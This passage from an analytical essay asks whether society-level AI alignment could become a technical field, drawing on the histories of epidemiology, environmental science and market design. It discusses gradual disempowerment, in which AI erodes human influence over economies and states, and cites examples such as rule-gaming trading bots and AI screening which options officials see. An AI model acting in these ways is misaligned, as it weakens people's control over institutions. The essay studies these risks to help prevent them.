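# Institutional conditions for building a technical field around a social goal, and what society-level AI alignment has and lacks

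## What society-level AI alignment is, and what makes a technical field

Society-level AI alignment is work on keeping economies, states and cultures responsive to human interests as artificial intelligence (AI) takes over more of their functions. So far it consists mostly of arguments, models and proposals. Epidemiology, environmental science and market design (the branch of economics that designs rules for auctions, matching systems and other ways of allocating things) started from social goals about as broad, and each became technical work with methods, jobs and users. They had support from some mix of five outside conditions: data infrastructure, legal mandates, dedicated agencies, funders and paying clients. Anyone who wants society-level alignment to become a field in the same sense has reason to ask how many of these conditions it has in late 2026.

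### One system and its user

Most alignment research concerns a single AI system and whoever it works for. The usual narrow definition comes from researcher Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), which calls a system aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. The definition covers the system's motives but not its knowledge or skill, so a system that buys apples for an operator who prefers oranges is still aligned if it mistakenly believes the operator wants apples. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano called this property intent alignment. He kept the definition narrow on purpose because a wider one would include problems that he thought were less urgent and that probably need quite different techniques.

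A society full of intent-aligned systems can still go wrong. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, give the example of trading bots that follow the letter of financial rules while violating their spirit, which gives the operator what it wants but harms other people. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points to public offices that take comments, applications and filings. Anyone could always submit hundreds of them, but the labour involved kept the numbers down. AI removes that labour, and the office is overwhelmed even though no single filing is improper.

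In experiments Großmann reviews, Shen and colleagues compared single agents with organisations of several agents, all running on models trained to follow the written principles for Anthropic's Claude. The organisations met business goals better but did worse on ethical criteria. Großmann concedes that no such experiment establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with, so the result is suggestive at most.

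### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because none of them could run without people. People steer these systems explicitly when they vote, strike, boycott and choose what to buy. They also steer them implicitly, because factories, ministries and newspapers need human labour and thought. This implicit steering is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

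The economy is the clearest case. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. Someone in a rich country can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas, mostly out of self-interest, supply it to people with money. People have money mainly because somebody needs their work. If AI does that work, consumers no longer get money from wages, and producers serve whoever has the money instead. People's explicit means of influence also weaken. A strike has little force against a firm that can use AI workers, and the rulers of a state funded by taxes on AI profits have little reason to care whether citizens have a voice.

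Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved into more complex ones. A calculator does the arithmetic, but a person has to know when arithmetic would help. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may take over that judgement as well. Firms would adopt it because their rivals do, because copying a trained system requires only computing power, and because minimum wages, safety standards and payroll taxes apply to human labour but not to software. Expecting this, employers and workers would invest less in human skills, which would speed up the change. Voters might be able to use the state to stop it, but the firms that gain from automation can spend part of that gain on influencing the state and public opinion. A defence in one part of society therefore has to withstand pressure from the others.

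Kulveit and colleagues use "gradual disempowerment" to mean a slow loss of human influence without any sudden takeover. This can happen without any AI system disobeying anyone, so they judge methods for aligning individual systems insufficient. They also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses a bargaining model to study the role of dependence. Humans and AI divide one unit of resources, of which humans get a share x. AI makes resources s times as productive in human hands, and human welfare is 1 − e^(−sx). Before AI, humans had all the resources and s was 1, so a share of h = 1/s leaves them exactly as well off as before. AI is fully productive only if humans get at least a share m, enough to sustain the labour, institutions and infrastructure it relies on. Below m, its productivity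 falls to a fraction θ of its full level, and θ measures its independence from people.

Suppose the AI side cares nothing for humans. Without them it keeps all the resources and produces θ (per unit of capability). If it gives humans a share x of at least m, it produces 1 − x, which is an improvement only when x is below 1 − θ. Humans, for their part, gain only when x is above h. An exchange that benefits both sides therefore exists only if

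θ < 1 − max(m, h).

Capability multiplies the value of both of the AI side's options by the same factor, so it cancels out when they are compared. If s = 5 and m = 0.1, humans need a fifth of the resources, and trade can protect them until AI produces 80% as much without them as with them. Beyond that point, humans must either be able to inflict large losses on the AI side or rely on it to care about them. Even before that point, a strong bargainer may refuse a beneficial deal.

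Mohseni assumes rather than derives that human leverage shrinks as AI improves. If new tasks for people keep appearing, AI's dependence on them need not end. The model also gives AI goals of its own, but Mohseni notes that if AI remains a tool, the second party is the people who control it. The model would then apply to the relationship between those people and everyone else, a case that intent alignment does not resolve. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion by considering natural selection among AI systems. It finds that dependence on people can favour behaviour that benefits them, provided that people preferentially restore the aligned systems after failures.

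Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the argument's feedback loops only ever reinforce the loss, as if a society could slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects mobilisation and conflict to divert or reverse the process, possibly before AI has displaced many people. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but expect competition to wear it down. They and Jedlička disagree about how strong the opposition would be, and the historical analogies he offers as heuristics cannot quantify it. The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* estimates that such outcomes are perhaps a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI, and adds that handing decisions to aligned AI could be good.

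Another doubt is whether today's institutions are fairly well aligned with what people want, as Kulveit and colleagues assume. The forum essay *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* objects that the rest of their argument depends on how true this is. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, think it is false of the economy. They argue that a system that pursues endless growth is already out of line with human wellbeing, so aligning AI means aligning the economy first. Much of this disagreement is about how well aligned institutions are, and better measurement could narrow it.

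### What society-level alignment would have to achieve

Welfare alone would be a poor measure of success. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer afford land, energy or other necessities, from relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich through capital ownership or redistribution while a shrinking share of the economy responds to their wishes. GDP would still look excellent in the relative case. Mohseni's baseline would miss this case too, because with s = 100 it counts humans as no worse off when they hold one per cent of all resources. Mohseni presents the baseline as the standard that optimists about human–AI partnership set for themselves, without claiming that it is the right one.

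The main thing to track is people's influence over institutions, meaning whether and how quickly firms, ministries and media change their conduct when people come to want something different. Society-level alignment would have to estimate how much of that responsiveness an institution has lost, identify the mechanism that used to maintain it, and put a substitute in place before the old mechanism fails. If a government no longer needs income tax, for example, something else has to make its officials answer to voters. The substitute also has to withstand outside pressure, such as lobbying by the firms that now pay the taxes.

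Researchers have not settled on a name for society-level AI alignment. Edelman and colleagues call their version full-stack alignment, meaning that AI systems and institutions should be aligned simultaneously with what people value, and they worry that the older label "sociotechnical alignment" will become an umbrella term that gives little guidance. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) adopts the phrase "institutional alignment", and *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) sets out seven principles for the institutions that govern interacting AI agents. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) deals with situational disempowerment, which is related to but distinct from the disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. It occurs when a person's own use of an AI assistant leaves them with distorted beliefs or with value judgements that are not really theirs,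 and the paper treats the kind Kulveit and colleagues describe as more structural and more permanent.

### The signs of a technical field

Scholars and funders have both listed what makes a field. Krishnan (2009), in *What are Academic Disciplines?*, gives six characteristics of a discipline: an object of research, accumulated specialist knowledge, theories and concepts that organise that knowledge, a terminology, methods, and some institutional form such as a university subject. Hammarfelt (2020), in *Discipline*, mainly emphasises the institutional side. Foundations want criteria for assessing their grant programmes. The James Irvine Foundation's *The Strong Field Framework* (2009) has five components: shared identity, standards of practice, a knowledge base, leadership and grassroots support, and funding with supporting policy. *Field Building Characteristics & Actors*, by Bridgespan,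 an adviser to nonprofits and funders, has six, including a common agenda, infrastructure and a role for public-sector systems. Bridgespan (2026) describes a foundation whose evaluators used such a framework on early mathematics teaching and assessed both the state of the field and what the children learned.

None of these lists has a separate entry for the person who uses the answers, though Bridgespan's public-sector item comes close. For a field that serves a social goal the gap matters, because a discipline can do well in universities for decades while no official or firm acts on it. A technical field, in the sense that fits the three precedents, shows five signs that an outsider can check:

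- Shared measures. Two teams that study the same case report the same quantity in the same unit, such as deaths per 1,000 people per year.
- Teachable methods. A newcomer can learn the work from a course or from supervised practice, and does not have to sit next to a founder.
- Recurring problems. Another outbreak, permit or auction comes along, and the skill from the last one applies.
- Paid posts, which employers keep filling when the holder leaves.
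- Users of the answers: people outside the field who decide differently because of a result.

By these signs society-level alignment is at an early stage. Its papers do not share a name for the problem, let alone a unit.

### Three precedents

Epidemiology grew from the goal of reducing deaths. Its technical question became who falls ill or dies, where, when and at what rate, and how those people differ from those who stay well. England and Wales began civil registration of deaths in 1837, and by the 1850s the statistician William Farr and the physician John Snow were comparing cholera deaths by district and water supply. Large long-term studies of smoking and heart disease date from the mid-twentieth century, and in 1951 the US started the Epidemic Intelligence Service, which trains disease investigators on the job.

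Environmental science began with a vaguer goal, a "clean" environment, which nobody could enforce as stated. Researchers made it measurable by asking what harm a given concentration of a pollutant does over a given period, and which sources must cut their emissions, and by how much, to keep the concentration below a harmful level. Chemists, ecologists and meteorologists had worked on parts of this problem since the nineteenth century, but their work became a field with its own degrees and consultancies mainly between the 1950s and the 1970s. The United States passed much of its environmental law and created its main federal environmental agency within a few years of 1970.

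Market design is the youngest of the three. Its goal is to get scarce things (hospital posts, radio spectrum, school places, donor kidneys) to the people who need them or can use them best, often where ordinary prices are unlawful or work badly. Economists study which rules make it safe for participants to state their true preferences, and which rules produce stable results, meaning that no two participants would both prefer a private deal with each other. David Gale and Lloyd Shapley proved in 1962 that a stable matching always exists in a simple two-sided market. Practical work grew rapidly in the 1990s, with the US spectrum auctions and a redesign of the system that matches new doctors to hospitals, and spread to school places and kidney exchange in the 2000s.

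The precedents had easier things to measure. Deaths are easy to recognise and count, and so are micrograms of soot with the right instrument. Market designers could take participants' rankings as given. Edelman and colleagues list kidney exchange and school choice among the systems that represent people only by their preferences, and think such systems reduce complex values to simple metrics. Taking preferences as given would be riskier for society-level alignment because, as Großmann argues, AI systems can change the preferences people would later use to judge them.

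### Five conditions and a test for each

The signs above are features of the field itself, while the five conditions have to be supplied by people outside it. Data infrastructure means records that someone collects repeatedly in a common form and that outside researchers can use. A legal mandate is a law that requires someone to answer a technical question or act on the answer. The most precise mandates include a trigger, which is a measured value at which the law requires action. A dedicated agency is a permanent public body responsible for the question, with staff who work on it. A funder pays for research or training without needing a particular answer, and a paying client buys an answer because it needs one to make a decision of its own.

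Funders and clients both provide money, but clients also need the results to make a decision. If a report never arrives, a foundation can write off the grant, but an official who must set a limit by June is stuck. Funders can therefore support basic methods that no client needs yet, though they may move on to another cause. Clients keep returning as long as they have to make the decision, but some would prefer a convenient answer.

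Mandates and agencies are often created together, but each can exist without the other. US law requires federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before major actions that significantly affect the environment. This duty falls on whichever agency plans the action, whether it builds roads or leases land. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention employs disease investigators, but they normally join a state's outbreak investigation at the state's invitation, and no law requires the state to invite them.

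| Condition | Test | Absent | Partial | Present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data infrastructure | Would collection go on if the present collector lost interest? | Nobody keeps repeated records in a common form | Records exist, but one organisation can stop or withhold them | A law, a contract or several collectors keep the series going, and outsiders can use it |
| Legal mandate | Does anyone break the law by leaving the question unanswered or ignoring the answer? | No | A duty exists but covers part of the question, lacks enforcement or has not taken effect | A duty in force covers the question, and a court or regulator can enforce it |
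| Dedicated agency | Would public employees still work on the question after a change of minister? | No public body works on it | A team works on it among other tasks, or at one minister's discretion | A standing body has the question as its duty, with its own staff and budget |
| Funder | Could a researcher spend five years on the question if the largest funder left? | No money exists for it | Money comes from one or two sources, or in short grants | Several independent funders pay for research and training over years |
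| Paying client | Would a decision of the buyer's suffer without the answer, and would the buyer pay again? | Nobody buys answers | Buyers pay once, or for a neighbouring question | Buyers return because the decision recurs |

For society-level alignment, "the question" in the table is whether people keep their influence over an institution as AI takes over its functions. A law that makes developers test models for hacking ability addresses a related question, so it rates "partial" at most. The tests deliberately favour durability, because the work of one enthusiastic collector or patron can look just like an established condition until that person leaves. A grade of "present" doesn't guarantee quality, since an agency can have a secure budget and still yield to the industry it oversees.

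## Collecting records that outside researchers can use

England and Wales have had a durable series of death records since 1837 because an 1836 act assigned each step of the work to a particular person or body. Parliament acted mainly because church registers of baptisms and burials served religious Dissenters badly and often failed families who had to prove a birth or a line of descent in court. But the new register books also had a column for the cause of death, which much of early epidemiology relied on.

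### Deaths in England and the United States

The Registrar-General, who ran the system, described how it worked in his first report (1839). Boards of guardians, the local bodies responsible for poor relief, had to divide their areas into districts and pay for register offices. The Registrar-General had to send the government a yearly count of births, deaths and marriages for Parliament. By September 1838 the country had 2,193 registrars of births and deaths. Nearly half already worked for the poor-relief system and about a quarter were doctors, so Parliament did not have to recruit an entirely new workforce.

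Someone present at the death or during the last illness, or failing that the occupier of the house, had to answer the registrar's questions. Doctors had no separate duty to certify the cause. To make up for this, the heads of the three main medical bodies, Halford, Cooper and Hingeston, pledged in *General Registration of Diseases* in July 1837 to name the fatal disease in each of their own cases. They urged other practitioners to leave a written statement with the household. The register's column for the cause of death had room for about ten words, so they asked for only the name of the disease, and for its common name where that was precise enough. An 1840 review headed *First Annual Report of the Registrar-General* warned that the value of the figures depended on how carefully doctors across the country did this. Parliament did not make medical certificates compulsory until 1874.

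Doctors used several names for the same disease and sometimes one name for several diseases, so someone had to decide which terms meant the same thing before deaths could be counted by cause. William Farr, who compiled the office's abstracts, drew up a classification and sorted the entries by it, starting with 141,607 deaths from the second half of 1837. *Mapmaking and Mapthinking*, a history of how Victorian doctors studied the geography of cancer, lists the classes in the fourth annual report as epidemic, endemic and contagious diseases; sporadic diseases of particular organs; sporadic diseases of "uncertain or variable seat", which included cancer; and external causes such as poisoning and injury. Putting the epidemic diseases in one class let anyone compare deaths from them in crowded and rural districts.

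The office also issued instructions for doctors and coroners. CDC's *Relevant Quotes from William Farr* shows that he expected other European countries to need similar instructions, adapted to their circumstances. An international list of 1893 kept his distinction between general diseases and those of a particular organ, and today's International Classification of Diseases descends from that list.

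Outsiders could use the records. In 1854 John Snow, who did not work at the office, asked it for a list of cholera deaths around Golden Square in London and used the addresses to link the outbreak to a pump in Broad Street. Parliament had already trusted the figures enough in 1848 to make a death rate a legal trigger.

The United States took far longer because the states controlled registration. The ten-yearly census asked households who had died in the past year, and families left out many deaths. In 1880 the federal census office began to use registration records from the places where it trusted them, which were Massachusetts, New Jersey, the District of Columbia and a number of cities. Because it could not order states to register deaths, it offered them a standard certificate and a model law, and admitted a state to the national "registration area" once the state recorded at least 90%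 of its deaths. In 1900 the area held about 40% of the population, and the last state, Texas, joined in 1933. Until then the "national" death rate covered a changing set of places that for decades left out much of the rural South, so part of any trend could come from adding new places.

### Carbon dioxide and air monitors

No law required anyone to measure carbon dioxide. In the 1950s the chemist Charles David Keeling found that air far from cities and forests always held about 310 parts per million of it. Earlier, cruder methods had given erratic readings. In 1958, with support from the US Weather Bureau, he began continuous measurements at its observatory on Mauna Loa, Hawaii, which he ran from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California. Within a few years the record showed a seasonal cycle and a steady rise, and he attributed the rise to fossil fuels.

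The record nearly ended several times. Sundquist and Keeling (2009), in *The Mauna Loa Carbon Dioxide Record*, used Charles Keeling's files to reconstruct its funding. They found a patchwork of support, the steadiest of which was a series of two- and three-year grants from the National Science Foundation. According to Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2025), budget cuts at the Weather Bureau threatened the observatory's science in 1963, and the record broke off briefly in 1964. Sundquist and Keeling think it would probably have stopped for good if Charles Keeling had not fought for it.

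Through the 1970s and 1980s, officials at the National Science Foundation and at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had taken over the observatory, tried to move all carbon dioxide monitoring to NOAA. Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Keeling Curve Lessons* recounts that the Department of Energy rescued the Scripps programme, but the programme then had to meet odd conditions, including a quota of two new discoveries a year.

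The officials had reasonable concerns. In 1965 a Weather Bureau manager asked Keeling what would happen to the world's supply of reference gases if he changed his interests or could not continue. The accounts of Keeling's struggles also come from his side. They rely heavily on his memoir and files, and his son and successor, Ralph Keeling, co-wrote the 2009 history.

Gas analysers need calibration against samples that hold a known amount of carbon dioxide. In the early 1970s Keeling's group compared several kinds of analyser and found that their reference gases, which they had mixed with nitrogen instead of air, had biased every reading since 1958. They raised the whole record by 2.5 to 4 parts per million, which is more than the concentration rose in a year. Most earlier conclusions still held because they relied on differences between readings. The group also kept the old gases alongside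 the new ones so that they could compare the two sets of measurements.

The record's fame did not secure its funding. The programme received around $700,000 a year until about 2010, when the National Science Foundation stopped paying. Ralph Keeling then cut staff and managed on about half as much, according to Scientific American's *Uncertain Future for Iconic "Keeling Curve" CO2 Measurements*. Scientific American's *“Keeling Curve” CO2-Monitoring Project Draws a Decent Donation* reported that the philanthropists Eric and Wendy Schmidt later gave $500,000 over five years. This replaced less than a third of the lost funding. Morgan and Keeling (2025), in *How the dismantling of NOAA threatens the Keeling Curve*, explain that funders like new work, while a long series necessarily continues the same work. They estimate that fewer than 30 people worldwide make sustained measurements of this kind.

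NOAA has kept an independent record since 1974, as UC San Diego's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Reaches 432 Parts per Million* notes, so NOAA and Scripps can check each other's measurements. But NOAA also runs the observatory, takes samples for Scripps and has supplied the reference gases since 1995, so cuts to its budget could end both records. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cuts that would close the observatory. Congress had left NOAA's budget largely intact by that August, Hawaiʻi Public Radio reported, but a proposal for the fiscal year that began in October 2026 would again cut Mauna Loa's funding, according to Scientific American.

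US monitors for ordinary air pollutants have firmer support. The Clean Air Act requires states to measure pollutants such as ozone and fine particles. Federal rules dating from 1979 specify the approved instruments, the minimum number of monitors for an area's population, and the deadline for sending readings to a national database. States run the monitors, partly with federal grants, and anyone can download the results. In 1995 the epidemiologist Arden Pope and colleagues combined pollution readings with records of about 550,000 adults in 151 metropolitan areas. After adjusting for smoking and other risks, they found death rates about 15% higher in the most polluted areas than in the cleanest.

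When a measurement has legal consequences, people also have a reason to influence it. Many particle pollution monitors run only one day in six, on a schedule the regulator publishes in advance. Using satellite data, the economist Eric Zou found that particle pollution was about 1.6% lower on the days the monitors ran, apparently because some places reduce emissions when they know they will be measured.

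### Bids and preference lists

Market designers seldom have to commission a data set, because every round of a matching system or auction leaves a record of the ranked lists or bids it needs to run. Participants submit these because they want the job, school place or licence. The organiser standardises them because the software accepts only one format, and pays for collecting them as part of running the scheme.

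Designers can use these records to test how a new procedure would have changed past results, whereas epidemiologists can't rerun a cholera outbreak with different drains. When Alvin Roth and Elliott Peranson redesigned the system that matches new US doctors to hospitals, they ran the old and new procedures on ranked lists from earlier years and found that roughly one applicant in a thousand would have got a different post.

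Whether outside researchers can see records depends on the organiser. The US communications regulator published the bids in its spectrum auctions, and economists used them to identify a threat that one bidder had sent another in the 1996–97 sale. Most bids were in round thousands of dollars, but the telephone company US West bid $313,378 and $62,378 for two Iowa licences that its rival McLeod had seemed sure to win. The last three digits matched the number of the lot for Rochester, Minnesota, where the two firms were competing, and McLeod soon withdrew from it. Publishing the bids had also made it possible for US West to send the threat.

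By-product data can also mislead because people fill in the form to get something. Until 2005, Boston families who ranked a popular school first and didn't get in had a lower chance of getting their other choices, so well-informed parents listed safer schools. Anyone who took those lists as true preferences would have underestimated demand for the popular schools.

### What cheaper satellite images did for research

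Researchers need to be able to afford records as well as have permission to use them. Landsat, a US satellite programme, has photographed the Earth's surface since 1972. In 1985 the government handed Landsat to a private operator, which charged $4,400 an image and banned buyers from sharing. The government took it back in 1995, cut the price to $2,500 and let scientists share images for free. A study of change in three places needs at least six images, so its data bill fell from $26,400 to $15,000, or less if a colleague already had some of them.

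Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, used this change to estimate how access affects research. They collected about 24,000 Landsat publications by more than 34,000 authors and extracted the places studied from titles and abstracts. To separate the effect of cheaper data from that of growing interest in the environment, they divided the Earth into blocks about 115 miles on each side. Clouds and technical faults had left some blocks with many good images by 1985 and others with few, and cheaper access should help research more where there were more images to buy. They compared blocks above and below the median number of good images, before and after 1995, allowing for fixed differences between blocks and for changes common to all blocks in a given year.

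Better access roughly tripled the number of publications per block per year, from a low base of 0.15, and raised the number of highly cited ones about sixfold. The chance that a block had any publication in a given year rose by about half. These figures compare the two kinds of block and don't measure worldwide growth. The result held when the team left out China, whose research output was growing quickly, and when they used other environmental publications as the comparison.

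The new work also came from different people, with the strongest growth among authors at lower-ranked universities and outside rich countries. Papers whose authors had not used Landsat when it was expensive introduced 3,982 new study locations, compared with 1,965 for papers with an experienced author. There were more newcomer papers, but each was also 15% more likely to cover a new place. Outside the United States, the average newcomer worked about 3,200 km from the newly studied site, while established researchers would have been about 5,800 km away. Newcomers also studied new subjects, such as a freshwater snail that spreads disease in China.

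The findings about who entered and what they studied are descriptive, because the comparison between blocks tests only the amount of research. Price and sharing rules also changed together, so we can't tell which mattered more, and all the findings concern one data set. Later events are consistent with them, though. *Benefits of the free and open Landsat data policy* reports that downloads rose substantially when the government put the images online for free in 2008. The lesson for a young field is that the people who hold a data set cannot foresee its best uses, and a high price or a ban on sharing keeps out other people who might find them.

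### Who holds the records of AI use

AI companies collect usage data as a by-product of their service, much as a matching scheme collects ranked lists, and they decide who may see it. Anthropic's Economic Index, begun in February 2025, uses the company's own model, Claude, to sort a sample of Claude conversations by work task, following a US Department of Labor list. It also separates automation, where the user hands a task over, from augmentation, where the user works through it with the model. In the first report, 57% of use was augmentation. In September 2025 Anthropic added business customers who connect their own software to Claude, and 77% of that use was automation. Outsiders can download aggregated figures but not the conversations.

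OpenAI published its largest usage study with outside economists in September 2025. Automated classifiers sorted about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, and by the end of that period more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work. The study excluded business accounts, software connections, and users who had opted out of having their messages used to train models. Earlier that year, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied dependence more directly in a four-week trial in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT. Heavier users reported more loneliness and more emotional dependence on it, but participants chose how much to use it, so this result doesn't establish that heavier use was the cause.

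Each company's data covers only its own customers and does not show what happens after a conversation ends. If an official asks for a draft decision, the log does not record whether she rewrote it or signed it unread. Either company could also stop publishing at any time. The automated sorting also raises Keeling's calibration problem. A company that switches to a better classifier has to re-sort a sample of old conversations with it, or differences caused by the new classifier will look like changes in society.

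The US Census Bureau is a more durable collector. Its Business Trends and Outlook Survey goes out every two weeks to a rotating sample of about 1.2 million firms, and since September 2023 it has asked whether they use AI. The Bureau publishes the results and lets approved researchers work with individual responses in secure centres. But answering is voluntary, and the survey leaves out government offices. The main question is also yes or no, so a firm where one clerk uses AI to edit emails counts the same as a firm that has delegated its hiring to AI. The question first asked about AI used in producing goods or services. When the Bureau widened it to any business function, the reported rate jumped immediately, creating another break that readers of the trend have to allow for.

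European law gives researchers a right to demand data, which neither source offers. Voluntary arrangements such as Social Science One, a scheme for studying Facebook, had let the company decide whether to share it. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, meaning they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers who belong to a research organisation and have no commercial interest in the work can apply to a national regulator, which can require the company to provide internal data. The project has to concern "systemic risks" in the EU, such as harm to elections, fundamental rights or public health. This procedure opened only in October 2025. A separate rule lets researchers collect data that is already public. The Commission fined the social network X €120 million in December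 2025, partly for obstructing such access.

The article does not cover most chatbots. At the start of 2026 the Commission had designated no stand-alone chatbot, although a designated service's duties also apply to AI features built into it, such as the summaries in Google Search. OpenAI had reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search function, well over the threshold, and the Commission was considering whether to treat ChatGPT as a search engine. Even then, designation might cover only the search function. A ministry's internal assistant or a bank's lending model is neither a platform nor a search engine, so the article does not cover it, whether or not ChatGPT is designated.

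Data infrastructure for society-level alignment therefore rates "partial" at best. The most durable data series covers firms' adoption of AI, and researchers' strongest right of access is to data from social media and search. Nobody is required to record how institutions divide decisions between people and machines.

### Measuring influence instead of use

If every programmer at a firm has AI write all the code, the adoption rate is 100%, whether the programmers now build things they could never have built before or approve work they no longer understand. The same person can gain abilities from AI and risk relying on it too much. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux describes using AI to write apps and simulations that used to be beyond him. He also writes down his own ideas before he consults a model, because he worries that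 he will accept whatever it gives him.

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), Boudreaux and the mathematician Alvin Moon propose measuring who can settle a decision. They start from social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions, in which a coalition is decisive for a choice if its members, when they agree, get their way whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if it loses that power when any member leaves. Their three metrics are the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition, meaning how many of the members are human.

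A hypothetical council planning committee has five human members and decides by majority vote. Any three members can decide, so there are ten minimal coalitions. AI systems then take over the seats one at a time, each with a full vote.

| Human members | AI members | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
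| 2 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

The minimal size is three in every row, so the change shows up only in composition. The first replacement removes six of the ten ways in which people could decide without any AI. After the second, the three remaining people can still win if they all agree. After the third, the remaining people can't win on their own, and the AI members can outvote them. Replacing one member can therefore affect control much more at some steps than at others.

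Moon and Boudreaux call this route AI enfranchisement and identify two others. One is human disenfranchisement, in which people lose their part in the decision. If the council abolishes two seats and leaves three human members, it has only three minimal coalitions, of two people each. Every member is still human, so the change shows up in the size and number of coalitions but not in their composition.

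The third route, agenda control, is the hardest to see. Suppose all five members are human, but a system picks three of forty planning applications for them to consider and nobody can retrieve the rest. The voting record looks the same as before, but an application now needs the system's selection as well as three votes, so the system belongs to every minimal coalition that can approve one. The metrics show this only if whoever applies them counts the screening as part of the decision.

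Moon and Boudreaux define the end state as a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices. An absolute monarch and a jury that must be unanimous also meet that condition, so it is a warning about AI only when combined with information about who or what belongs to the coalition and some evidence about whether people could regain their place. They recommend checking whether people could regain it separately, by asking whether an organisation still has the skills and institutional knowledge to return decisions to people. They also suggest minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes areas such as military applications and critical infrastructure.

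People can keep their formal seats and still lose influence, though. A member who approves every AI recommendation in ten seconds counts as fully human in the table. RAND's interview adds more practical indicators: how often people override a recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the system handles. Boudreaux and his colleagues are developing "agency audits" that would assess such effects when a new model comes out.

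A low override rate is ambiguous too, since it could mean that the staff are inattentive or that the advice is good. Testers can slip faulty recommendations into the queue and count how many the staff catch, but this mainly tests attention to the errors that the testers think of. It also misses officials who spot a mistake but let it through because correcting it would expose the office to a lawsuit. Interviews with people who use AI in a particular job could help, since these people can explain which decisions the job used to leave to them.

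A more mathematical remedy would define empowerment as the range of outcomes a person can bring about. The measure also has to account for what people understand, because otherwise someone with a remote control for the universe and no labels on the buttons would score very highly.

*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes an index of power between groups of people, such as AI companies, academia and civil society. It would cover the sources of a group's power, the means the group uses, and the scope and degree of its influence over others. Experts from each group would choose the indicators through repeated anonymous surveys. The index suits the case where AI remains a tool and the people who control it gain at everyone else's expense. So far it is a framework without data, which is the first of ten steps in the official handbook the team follows. The website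 *Tracking AI Influence* gathers indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and the state, which is quicker, but any ambiguity in those indicators carries over.

A single office could start with a much smaller record, logging for each case the AI recommendation, the final decision, the minutes a person spent on it and any later reversal on appeal. Two offices that used the same form could compare results, and outsiders could check whether human review still changed any decisions. The log would have to stay out of staff appraisals, or employees would adjust their habits to it, as staff in some places apparently do on monitoring days. For example, a clerk who knows that auditors want to see 5% of recommendations overturned can easily overturn that many, whether or not they were wrong.

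## Writing the goal into law

An office that voluntarily logs its AI-assisted decisions can stop as soon as the results are embarrassing. A law can require it to continue, and can require somebody to act on the results. To write a goal such as "healthy towns" or "clean air" into law, a legislature has to turn it into a question that somebody can answer, and the wording then shapes what researchers work on for decades. Four statutes behind the three precedents did this in different ways. One set a numerical trigger, one set a standard with regular scientific review, one imposed a duty to assess before acting, and one granted a power with stated aims and a deadline.

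### A death rate that could bring an inspector

Britain passed the Public Health Act in August 1848, as cholera approached again from the Continent. Under section 8, reproduced in the Irish Statute Book's *Public Health Act 1848*, a new central body called the General Board of Health could send an inspector to any place where yearly deaths had averaged more than 23 per thousand over at least seven years. The national rate was about 22, so a town only slightly worse than average could qualify. A tenth of the ratepayers could also ask for an inspector, whatever the death rate. The inspector would examine sewers, water supply and burial grounds.

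A town of 20,000 people with 500 deaths a year has a death rate of 25 per 1,000, which meets the condition if that is its average over seven years. Chance alone typically moves a yearly count of 500 by about 22 deaths (its square root), or 1.1 per 1,000. Averaging over seven years reduces this variation to about 0.4 per 1,000, although a severe epidemic could still raise the average.

The population figure was harder to get right. The census was taken only every ten years, so someone had to estimate growth in between. If the town had grown to 22,000, the same 500 deaths gave a rate of 22.7, below the trigger. The rate also depended on where the boundaries were drawn. A mortality return for the City of London held by the Wellcome Library gives a rate of 30 for the whole City, but the rates for its sub-districts run from about 20 to 40, and two are below 23. The act exempted the City, so these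 figures only illustrate the problem. In 1844 the actuary F. G. P. Neison had shown that a place with many infants or old people can have a high death rate without being unhealthy. He had also worked out how to adjust for age, but Parliament used the unadjusted rate.

A high death rate allowed the General Board to act but did not require it to. Under section 8, the Board could send an inspector "if and when they shall think fit", although the Health Foundation summarises the act as setting up local boards of health in places with high death rates. The later steps, which the Irish Statute Book also reproduces, were slow and public. The inspector had to give fourteen days' notice in a newspaper and on church doors, hear anyone who wanted to speak, and write a report. The Board had to publish the report locally and allow at least a month for written objections. If no ratepayers had petitioned,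 Parliament then had to confirm the Board's order before the act applied to the town.

The procedure still created regular technical work. Somebody had to compute the rates, and inspectors, many of them engineers, had to examine drains and wells in hundreds of towns to explain them. The trigger was used to screen for towns to investigate, and the inspectors then established what was wrong there.

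### Standards that scientists must revisit

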